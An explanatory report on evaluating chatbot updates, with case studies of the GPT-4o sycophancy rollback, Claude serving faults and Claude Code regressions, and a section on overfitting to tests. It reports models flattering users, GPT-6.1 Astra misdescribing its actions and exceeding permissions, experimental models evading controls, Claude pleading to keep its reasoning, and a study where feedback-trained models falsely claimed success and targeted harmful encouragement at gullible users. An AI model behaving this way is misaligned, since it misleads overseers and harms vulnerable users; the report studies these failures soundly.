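Itzhak and colleagues tested how much a preference between two models depends on the user. They wrote profiles of a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer, and gave each a set of weights for seven qualities. The beginner, for example, wanted very clear explanations, while the developer wanted concise answers with little guidance.

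Two models then attempted 100 short programming problems. If only one of them produced a correct program, it won. If both or neither did, language models judged the replies from the user's point of view on each quality, and the weights determined the winner. The researchers repeated the comparison after having a language model rewrite each problem as that user might have asked it. As a control, they also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user.

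The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model:

| Wording of the problem | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Neutral rewording | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| Rewritten for the user | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

With the original wording, the developer's profile favoured GPT-5.1 over GPT-OSS-20B almost every time, and the other three profiles almost never did. Rewriting the problems reversed the result for the beginner and the intermediate learner, and raised the average preference for GPT-5.1 across the four profiles from 26% to 58%. This is probably because GPT-5.1 tends to give short solutions by default, while GPT-OSS-20B explains at length like a tutor, and GPT-5.1 adapted once a message made clear that a beginner was asking.

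If these results hold for real people, a team of engineers could make the mistake of choosing the version that suits them. They could also try to judge on a beginner's behalf but still type their questions like engineers, and so reject a model that would have served actual beginners well.

However, the evidence for this comes almost entirely from language models. GPT-5.1 was one of the two models compared, the rewriter of the problems, and one of the three judges. The results were mostly similar when another company's model rewrote the problems, so favouritism in the rewriting is a less likely explanation. The preference also shifted far less between two Qwen models, where the larger one won 54% of the time under the beginner's profile with either wording.

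The researchers asked six graduate students to check some of the judgements. On the original problems, the students agreed with the language models 89% of the time and with one another 94% of the time. These figures are probably higher than usual, because the researchers chose shorter comparisons on which at least two of the automated judges agreed. Only eight of the 32 comparisons used rewritten problems, and agreement on these was too low to support a conclusion. The check also left out the pair of models in the table. The check therefore gives some support to the general method with the original wording, but hardly any to the reversal.

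### Length, style and order

A reader can also prefer a reply for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Longer replies may look more thorough. Suppose reviewers choose the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time, and the new version writes the longer one in 80% of pairs. The new version will win 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of comparisons without being any better.

The team can check for this by calculating the win rate separately for pairs in which the new reply is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. In this example the rates are 60% and 40%, and their simple average of 50% correctly shows no preference apart from length. But this method can overcorrect if the longer replies contain an explanation that users need, because their length is then part of what makes them better.

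The order in which replies appear also affects judgement. If readers choose the first reply 55% of the time when two versions are equally good, a team that always shows the new version first will see it win 55% of comparisons without any improvement. Choosing at random which version appears first removes this advantage on average.

Researchers now routinely take such precautions with language models that judge replies. Itzhak and colleagues had theirs judge every pair twice, once in each order. A person would remember the first reading, so random order is the practical substitute. These precautions do not show how strong the effects are in human testers. A team would benefit from measuring them on its own reviewers by including some pairs in which both replies come from the same version. Any consistent preference in those pairs must come from something other than the change under test.

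### Turning a suspicion into a count

Some of OpenAI's testers had a vague feeling that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Such a feeling is hard to weigh against a table of good scores. A tester can make a much stronger case by turning her impression into a count, which often takes only a day or two.

Suppose an evaluator feels that a new version of the chatbot lectures people. She should write this down, with the date, before she sees any other results. If she waits, she may dismiss the feeling after seeing good scores, or decide after seeing bad ones that she had noticed a problem all along.

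Next she collects examples and runs the same messages through the old version. Eight replies with unwanted moral advice would be evidence of a change only if the old version lectured less. She should also keep some replies that came close to lecturing, because these will help her define lecturing.

She then has to define "lecturing". When Askell wants a model to recognise a property of a reply, such as rudeness, she names the property, explains what she means by it, and looks for the cases that someone would be most likely to misunderstand. If the model gets one wrong, she adds instructions or includes the case as an example. The definition of lecturing might be a warning or moral advice that the user did not ask for and does not need. Advice to see a doctor would then be acceptable when a user wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A reminder about food hygiene in a recipe for roast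 chicken is a borderline case that the definition should cover.

Colleagues often discover at this step that they have been talking about different things. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees held a meeting to clarify what her team was evaluating, and found that the designers and product managers had a different idea of it from the engineers. They eventually chose to evaluate whether answers were grounded in the customer's documents, largely because people objected to this idea least. Definitions can also drift as people grade, so they should be settled before the count begins.

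Suppose other people read 60 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same message, in random order and without labels, and choose the reply that lectures more. They choose the new version in 24 pairs, the old version in 9, and see no difference in 27. If the two versions were equally prone to lecturing, a split of 24 to 9 or more in either direction would occur only about 1.4% of the time, so the result supports the tester's suspicion.

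The messages in that test may still be ones she chose because they had gone wrong. The last step is to repeat the count on fresh messages, preferably a random sample from the log. If the difference disappears, it may have been due to chance, or the new version may lecture only on the kinds of subjects she tends to raise. A second count on new messages about those subjects would distinguish the two.

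Even a confirmed difference does not prove that the new version is worse, because some users may want the extra warnings. A separate group of readers should therefore choose which reply they would rather have received, without being told anything about lecturing. Some of these readers should resemble the users the change affects.

The team also needs to decide beforehand what it will do with the answer. One of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed asked her own colleagues whether they would withdraw their product if it scored badly, and nobody replied. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements. If a team finds that its chatbot seems patronising, for example, it still has to work out whether to change the system prompt, the length of the replies or the model itself. Defining the problem more precisely, for instance as "adds unrequested warnings",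 helps the team see where to start.

### Automating the search for differences

Software can carry out much of this procedure. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, define a "vibe" as any perceptible way in which two texts can differ, such as from formal to friendly. Their system looks for traits that distinguish two models:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired replies and proposes traits, with a description of what it means to be high or low on each.
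2. Two other language models decide which reply in each pair ranks higher on a trait. Each judges the pair in both orders, and the system records a tie for any judge whose answer depends on the order.
3. The system discards a trait if the judges agree too little (a Cohen's kappa below 0.2) or if it barely separates the models.
4. GPT-4o looks for further traits in the pairs that the existing ones fail to tell apart.

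Each pair scores +1 when the first model ranks higher, −1 when the second does and 0 for a tie, and the measure of separation is the average score over all pairs. In the lecturing example it would be (24 − 9) / 60 = 0.25. Dunlap and colleagues discard traits that score below 0.05, then test the rest on pairs the system has not used before.

The system described Llama-3-70b as friendlier, funnier and more willing to say controversial things than the other models people had compared it with in real conversations. The traits it found predicted which model had written a reply 80% of the time, but predicted which reply people preferred only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some of the shortfall must come from people disagreeing with each other, but recognising a model's manner is evidently much easier than knowing whether people will like it.

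The 80% figure also means that removing the labels from a pair of replies may not hide which model wrote them. A tester who has used the new version for a week will probably recognise its replies, so a blind comparison should use readers who have not used that version.

Dunlap and colleagues checked the system against earlier research in which 200 people had compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and described the differences. The system found most of the same differences, including that ChatGPT's answers were longer, more formal and less emotional. It missed their observations that ChatGPT may invent facts and that it kept to the literal question, whereas human writers inferred what the person wanted. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o missed these traits because they reflect weaknesses of GPT models.

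## What happened when people said something was wrong and the tests did not?

Three times between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic released changes that passed its checks, heard from people that something was wrong, and later published an account of the failure. These accounts are the best public evidence of what a company does when people report a problem that its tests don't show.

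### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions and tested on users the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. The winner, which staff called HH, gave replies that users preferred and made them more likely to come back each day. By then, the return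 rate had become an important measure of success at the company.

The vibe check went less well, but accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH seemed too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed the problem among themselves but left it out of their formal findings. The difference matters because a team can count instances of a named fault, but not of a model feeling "slightly off."

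OpenAI's launch checks did not test for sycophancy, so the good scores were no evidence that the update was free of it. The company had to decide whether a few experts' unease was enough reason to withhold a version that users seemed to like, and it chose to release it. Lambert finds this understandable because AI researchers are used to improving whatever they can measure, and having so many measurements makes it easy to believe they cover everything. He adds that slightly odd models are common and that testers can find it hard to tell whether they are imagining a fault.

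The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and it began restoring an older version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the older version back by Tuesday and that paying users were due to get it later that day. ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users at the time.

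The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, but the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a default model that validated users less, GPT-5, until August. An earlier sign of trouble had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

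OpenAI said it would let behavioural problems block a launch, add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give hands-on testing more weight and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the rollback, it also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, sjadler (2025), a former head of dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, doubted that the lack of a sycophancy test was the whole explanation. Such a test would have helped only if it had included the kinds of conversation in which the model flattered people, and if the company had treated a bad score as a reason to wait. The pressure to favour usage also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose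 goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Claude, August and September 2025

In 2025, three faults in the systems serving Claude made its replies worse. These faults did not come with a new model that testers could try. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found these first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

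Reading a few transcripts would probably not have helped at first. The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The chance that 100 randomly chosen requests include none of the affected ones is

0.992^100 ≈ 0.45

or 45%. A reviewer would need about 370 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one.

Even then, she would have to recognise it. A misrouted request could still get a good answer, and Claude also gives poor answers when nothing is wrong with the servers. If 2% of ordinary replies were poor, compared with 10% of misrouted ones, the fault would raise the overall rate from 2% to 2.06%. To detect that change reliably, a team would have to read about 760,000 replies from before the fault began and as many from after. In the worst hour of 31 August, when the fault affected 16% of requests, the overall rate would have been 3.3%, and about 2,500 replies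 from each period would have been enough.

Some users could notice the problem more easily because their messages kept going to the same faulty server, so they got one poor reply after another. A random sample would have scattered those replies among thousands of good ones. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

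Their reports were nevertheless confusing, because two more faults began on 25 and 26 August, each with different symptoms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so many customers could correctly report no change. On 29 August a routine server adjustment made misrouting much more common and complaints jumped, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the complaints to the adjustment.

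Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The compiler bug was especially hard to find because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis.

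After eight days, Anthropic undid the change that had inserted stray foreign characters. It released a fix for the routing error on 4 September, a month after the error began, but needed two more weeks to install it on every platform. It reversed the change behind the compiler bug for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, after users described matching problems. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution.

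Anthropic promised continuous testing on the live systems, evaluations that could better distinguish a working set-up from a broken one, and tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment and asked users to keep reporting problems.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code lets Claude read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product, none of which altered the models themselves:

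| Change | Purpose | Introduced | Undone or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Shorter waits | 4 March | 7 April |
| Delete old reasoning when a user returns after an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | 26 March | 10 April |
| Tell Claude to write less | Less wordy replies | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic had seen the effect of the first change in its own evaluations, where medium effort gave slightly worse results in much less time. The company considered the tradeoff worthwhile. Users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, because they were content with it or had never noticed the setting. After more complaints, the company decided it had made the wrong choice.

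The second change contained a bug. The software should have deleted Claude's earlier reasoning once, when the user came back, but it did so again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed several human and automated reviews, software tests and trial use by staff. The fault occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

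The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. The company didn't give a margin of error or say how many evaluations it had run, and if it ran enough, one would show a drop by chance. But chance is a less likely explanation when two models show a similar drop, and removing one line had little downside.

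For weeks Anthropic and its customers disagreed about whether there was a problem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, which left some users feeling "gaslit". Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who had no part in the investigation, concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" and singled out the deletion bug.

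Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It would give changes that might make Claude less capable a longer trial period and release them gradually. The continuous testing it had promised in September 2025 would probably not have caught these faults, because that testing was for the systems that serve the model and these faults were in the software around it.

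### An audit from outside

One customer, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, tried to prove the decline with numbers. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that she filed a complaint with Anthropic on 2 April, three weeks before the company published its explanation. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her as saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

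The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted the full text. It compares a good period, up to 12 February, with a bad one that began on 8 March:

| Measure | Good period | Bad period |
|---|---|---|
| Files read for each file edited | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
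| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

These are sensible things to count, because a programmer who edits code without reading it will probably break something, and someone who interrupts Claude has usually seen it going wrong. Users can also read all their own logs, so the privacy rules that hindered Anthropic's engineers did not apply to them.

But the audit has serious limits. The files come from four projects on one user's machine. Claude itself wrote the analysis and included a plea to have its ability to think restored. The good period is short, partly because Claude had deleted most of the January logs. It contained only about 1,200 edits, if 72 edits were 6.2% of its total, compared with about 15,000 in the bad period.

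The user, benvanik, also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. Many of these sessions used helper agents to do research, and an edit might count as careless if a helper, rather than the agent making the edit, had read the file. Running more sessions may also make interruptions more frequent, since a person supervising ten has less time to explain what each should do.

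The most striking figure in the audit is also the weakest evidence. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. But benvanik wrote the script in response to such behaviour and added each phrase after a specific incident. The script did not exist earlier, so the lack of earlier detections does not show that the behaviour was new.

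The dates do not fit Anthropic's explanation very well either. Claude was reading only 2.8 files for each edit in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes, so most of the fall had already happened. The audit attributes the decline to a reduction in Claude's hidden reasoning, but it estimates the length of that reasoning indirectly. Another possible cause is Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had introduced in Claude Code that February. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the symptoms in the audit closely match Anthropic's three causes, but that Anthropic's account does not verify every claim. The audit is good evidence that this user's sessions went worse in March than in early February, but much weaker evidence of the cause.

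Other outside measurements are inconclusive. Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. She also cites the head of another security firm, TrustedSec, who said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode compared different models, whereas TrustedSec followed one product over time, so a fault in Claude Code could affect TrustedSec's result without affecting Veracode's.

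### Complaints that may have been wrong

Users can also complain of a decline that has not happened. The nearest documented example concerns Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that complaints of worse performance increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025. OpenAI saw no immediate sign of a problem in its staff's own use or in its main product statistics, but it still assigned several engineers to investigate full time for a week, moved all its employees to the same set-up as its customers and sorted through more than 100 reports a day.

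The engineers found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. They did find several small ones:

- Some older machines gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI removed them.
- A bug made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
- When a session becomes too long, Codex summarises it and starts again from the summary. Performance fell with each summary, and a growing share of sessions was reaching that point.

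The last of these could make the product seem worse even if OpenAI had changed nothing, because people were giving it longer tasks. Measurements showed that Codex's response times had improved overall, so users who said it had become slower were largely mistaken. But in a few of the sessions that users reported, the model was repeating tasks with longer and longer time limits, so those people had good reason to complain.

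The investigation also missed a fault that Fitch, an outside developer, describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. The fault had been in Codex since 1 October 2025 and was still there when OpenAI published its findings at the end of that month. Fitch reported it with a diagnosis on 8 January 2026. It appeared only in OpenAI's public release and only on computers set up in certain ways, and Fitch says it produced no obvious error message. This is Fitch's own account and does not establish how many people were affected, but it is a reason to be cautious when a company investigates a complaint and dismisses it.

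More recent complaints have not turned out to be clear false alarms either. In May 2026, according to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of Codex acknowledged reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse, and announced the next day that his team had fixed two issues that could explain them.

Another dispute was still open at the start of December 2026. OpenAI was merging ChatGPT's "Chat" and "Work" modes, beginning with a small group of paying users. TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone* quotes early users who found the merged version impersonal and disliked its constant offers of options. These users are objecting to a deliberate change, so OpenAI does not need to search for a hidden bug. But it cannot tell from a few posts how many other people would agree with them.

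### Why published failures are a biased sample

Lambert quotes a remark by Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right". The GPT-4o case fits that remark, but the three cases together cannot show whether it is true, or whether a company should always trust uneasy testers. The companies published these cases because something had gone wrong, and they don't write post-mortems about updates that worried testers but turned out well.

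Suppose that a company releases 100 updates, of which 10 are bad, and that it could have had either of two teams of testers:

| | Cautious team | Nervous team |
|---|---|---|
| Bad updates that worry them | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Good updates that worry them | 2 of 90 | 40 of 90 |
| Share of their worries that are justified | 80% | 17% |

Both teams would write the same ten post-mortems, eight of which would say that testers had sensed a problem. Yet worries are usually right on the cautious team and usually wrong on the nervous one. To tell the teams apart, a reader would need to know how the testers felt about the 90 good updates. OpenAI has described its testers' unease about only one of its five major updates to GPT-4o.

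A company might still do well to act on the nervous team's worries. Assuming the extra time was enough to find the fault, delaying 48 updates would stop eight bad ones, or one for every six delays. This is worthwhile if a bad release does more harm than six delays. When a delay means two days on a blind comparison of replies, and a bad release means flattering hundreds of millions of people, the company can tolerate many false alarms. It could tolerate fewer if every worry meant retraining the model.

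Anthropic found users' first reports of a decline hard to distinguish from normal variation in both 2025 and 2026, which implies that there are always some such complaints. The public record shows the two occasions when a rise in complaints led to the discovery of real faults, but not how often complaints rose similarly and no fault was found.

The published cases probably also make people seem more reliable at noticing faults than they are, because a fault that neither tests nor people notice never gets a post-mortem. The sycophantic March version of GPT-4o, which most ChatGPT users had, drew no comparable outcry.

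### When the tests raised the alarm

In September 2026 OpenAI's tests found a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had seen it. The company shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would use outside tools when this was unsafe.

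The new model was better in at least one way, since it gave up less readily when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. Users might well have preferred the more persistent assistant in an A/B test, much as they had preferred HH.

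OpenAI had an easier decision than in April 2025 because its tests had identified particular faults, which it could compare with those of the previous model. The risks were also more obvious, since the company was already reviewing incidents in which its experimental models had evaded controls. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise to let bad behaviour block a launch, but it does not show what the company would do if good scores again conflicted with a vague feeling that something was wrong. People outside the company also cannot check whether shelving the model prevented any harm. OpenAI did not stop releasing models for long. *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) describes paying customers using GPT-6.2 by late November.

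A bad test result does not always stop a release. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's own report found that the update made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of its measures, though fewer than the model from August. Its scores also fell on tests of health advice:

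| Test (out of 100) | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench, harder questions | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

The last of these drops is probably not due to chance. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97 points, and if the old version's was similar, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors.

OpenAI released the update anyway and disclosed these results, in keeping with its 2025 promise to disclose known limitations. It may have judged that less flattery was worth a few more mistakes. But its announcement did not compare how much the two versions flatter people, so outsiders cannot check whether flattery decreased.

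## How does a team come to overfit to what it looks at?

After the failures of 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised more tests. New tests help, but a team that keeps changing its chatbot until the tests look good may improve little else. This is called *overfitting*, when improvement on the examples a team has examined does not carry over to the rest. A team can overfit without being dishonest, by repairing only the failures it has read, picking whichever of many versions scored best by luck, or tuning its product against one test set for months. A fresh sample of conversations will expose all of these errors, but not a model that has learned to get high scores from a particular judge, because the same judge will score the fresh sample just as highly.

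### Repairing the failures someone has read

Suppose a reviewer reads 200 conversations and finds 20 failures, a rate of 10%. Engineers then adjust the system prompt and the training data until the new version handles all 20 properly. The failure rate on these 200 conversations is now zero, but some of the fixes are narrow. For example, an instruction not to congratulate people on stopping a medicine may not help someone who wants to halve the dose. If the fixes prevent half of the failures in other conversations, a fresh sample will show a failure rate of about 5%.

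The team has halved its failures, which is a good result, but it would be wrong to report zero. The rule of three can't be used here to put the rate below 1.5% (3/200), because it assumes that the conversations had no influence on the version under test, and the engineers used them to decide what to change. OpenAI saw a similar gap between reported errors and errors overall when it replayed users' conversations.

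The team can estimate how often fixes carry over to failures the engineers haven't seen by hiding ten of the 20 failures from them. If the engineers fix the other ten and the new version then handles five of the hidden ten, the fixes seem to carry over about half the time. With so few cases, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%.

Fixes probably carry over least to conversations unlike the ones the team reads. If the sampling frame excludes opted-out users and temporary chats, a fresh sample from it will not show how little the fixes have helped there.

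### Choosing the best of many versions

A team can also overfit without reading any conversations. Suppose it builds 20 versions that each satisfy 80% of users, and tests each on its own sample of 1,000 conversations. The standard error of each score is 1.26 points, so the scores will scatter around 80% by chance. If the team picks the version with the highest score, that score will on average be about 82.4%, which is 1.87 standard errors too high. A second test of the same version will probably give a score around 80%.

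The exaggeration grows with the number of versions, but slowly:

| Equally good versions | Winner's average excess, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Real versions usually differ somewhat, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. If both the true differences and the errors follow a bell curve, the genuine share is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

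where τ (tau) is the standard deviation of true quality among the versions and σ (sigma) is the standard error of each score. When the two are equal, half of the lead is real. With four times as many conversations per version, σ halves and the real share rises to 80%. Picking the top scorer is therefore sensible. The mistake is to quote the score that won it the place, and the team can avoid this by testing the winner again on new conversations.

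### Asking the same test set again and again

In machine learning, a *holdout set* is a set of examples that developers keep out of training so they can use it for testing. An engineer might edit the system prompt, run an automatic test on 500 held-out messages, see the score rise by a point and keep the edit. After a hundred such edits, she may have fitted the prompt to those 500 messages without reading any of them. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, gives almost the same example, in which a company repeatedly uses an internal benchmark before deploying changes. Amanda Askell's advice to write the tests first and then find a prompt that passes them carries the same risk if the team never writes new tests.

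Statisticians call this *adaptive data analysis*, meaning that each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones. Without that dependence, reuse does little damage. If a team fixes *k* versions in advance and tests them all on *n* conversations, the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε (epsilon) is at most

2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*)

With 10,000 conversations, a team can be 95% confident that one version's score is within 1.4 points of its true value, or that the scores of 1,000 versions are all within 2.3 points of theirs. These margins no longer apply once the results of one test influence the next version.

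*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how bad the damage can be by describing an attack on competitions, such as those the company Kaggle hosts, in which entrants submit predictions and see their scores on hidden answers. The attacker submits random guesses to a series of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The kept submissions are, on average, very slightly better than chance on the hidden answers, and the vote combines these advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 random submissions, the final entry would score about 57%, but it would get 50% on new questions. With *k* submissions and *n* hidden answers, the gap between the score and the true accuracy grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), far faster than when the submissions are fixed in advance.

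Someone following ordinary good practice can also overfit. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated cases with 10,000 attributes each and labelled them at random, so that no rule could predict the labels more than half the time. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed related to the labels in the training data, dropped those that failed a check against a holdout set of 10,000 cases, and combined 500 of the rest into one rule. When tested on the same holdout set, the rule appeared to be right more than 63% of the time.

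Dwork and colleagues designed a *reusable holdout* to prevent this. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. The analyst studies the training data freely and asks about some average, such as the accuracy of a rule.
2. The algorithm compares the average in the training data with the average in the holdout set.
3. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
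4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. The method also comes with a guarantee. To keep every answer within τ of the truth, except with probability β (beta), the holdout set needs a size of the order of

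(ln(*m*/β) / τ²) × min(*B*, √(*B* × ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ)))

where *m* is the number of questions and *B* is the budget. (Here τ is the permitted error.) Because *m* appears only inside logarithms, the analyst can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them use up the budget. The budget itself can grow roughly with the square of the size of the holdout set.

The hidden constants are large, however. With those in the proof, a team with a budget of ten that asks 100 questions and permits an error of 5 points needs about 55 million holdout cases. It could get the same guarantee with 166,000 cases by drawing a fresh sample of 1,660 for every question. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's values for direct use, and their experiment needed only 10,000 cases, so the method may work well in practice with far fewer cases than the proof requires.

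Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is simpler and suits a team that mainly wants to know how good its best version is. The Ladder reports a new version's score only if that version beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. In the variant that sets its own margin, the new version must beat the previous best by about one standard error of the difference between the two. This hides small lucky gains from the team, so it can't build on them.

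With *k* submissions and *n* test cases, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), and Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do better than the order of √(log *k*/*n*). If a team with 4,000 test cases goes from 100 submissions to 10,000, the potential error from publishing every score rises tenfold, while the Ladder's bound rises by about 11%. Because the Ladder's bound has a cube root rather than a square root, halving it takes roughly eight times as many cases instead of four.

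Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of cases it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Ten product teams that each tune against the same set and share what they learn would be similar to one participant with ten accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits the exact scores the Ladder still releases, and proposes releasing an estimate from a random resampling of the data instead.

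### Training on the signal that does the judging

Reinforcement learning can produce overfitting that is harder to correct, because it makes the model more likely to do whatever the reward favours. If a team rewards the model for high ratings and then uses the same ratings to judge whether it has improved, it will appear to have improved even where it earned them by flattery or deceit. Collecting more conversations will make the estimate more precise but won't remove this bias.

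Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (This is separate from OpenAI's replay study, whose first author is also named Williams.) They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, in repeated rounds. In each round, the model held conversations, another language model playing the user gave some of them a thumbs up or down, and training made the approved behaviour more likely.

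The conversations began from about 128,000 invented situations of four kinds:

| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user talks about a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs | Encourage the harmful wish |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
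| A user asks about politics | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit. This is reasonable for the failed bookings, because no user can see the tool's error message, but unrealistic for personal problems, because many people would object to a chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs.

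Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the personal-problems experiment with a mixture of users. Most rewarded sensible advice, and as few as 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The background information described this small group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and give the rest appropriate advice, which earned good ratings from both groups. The researchers report that the model could use other cues, so the effect did not depend on calling the users gullible.

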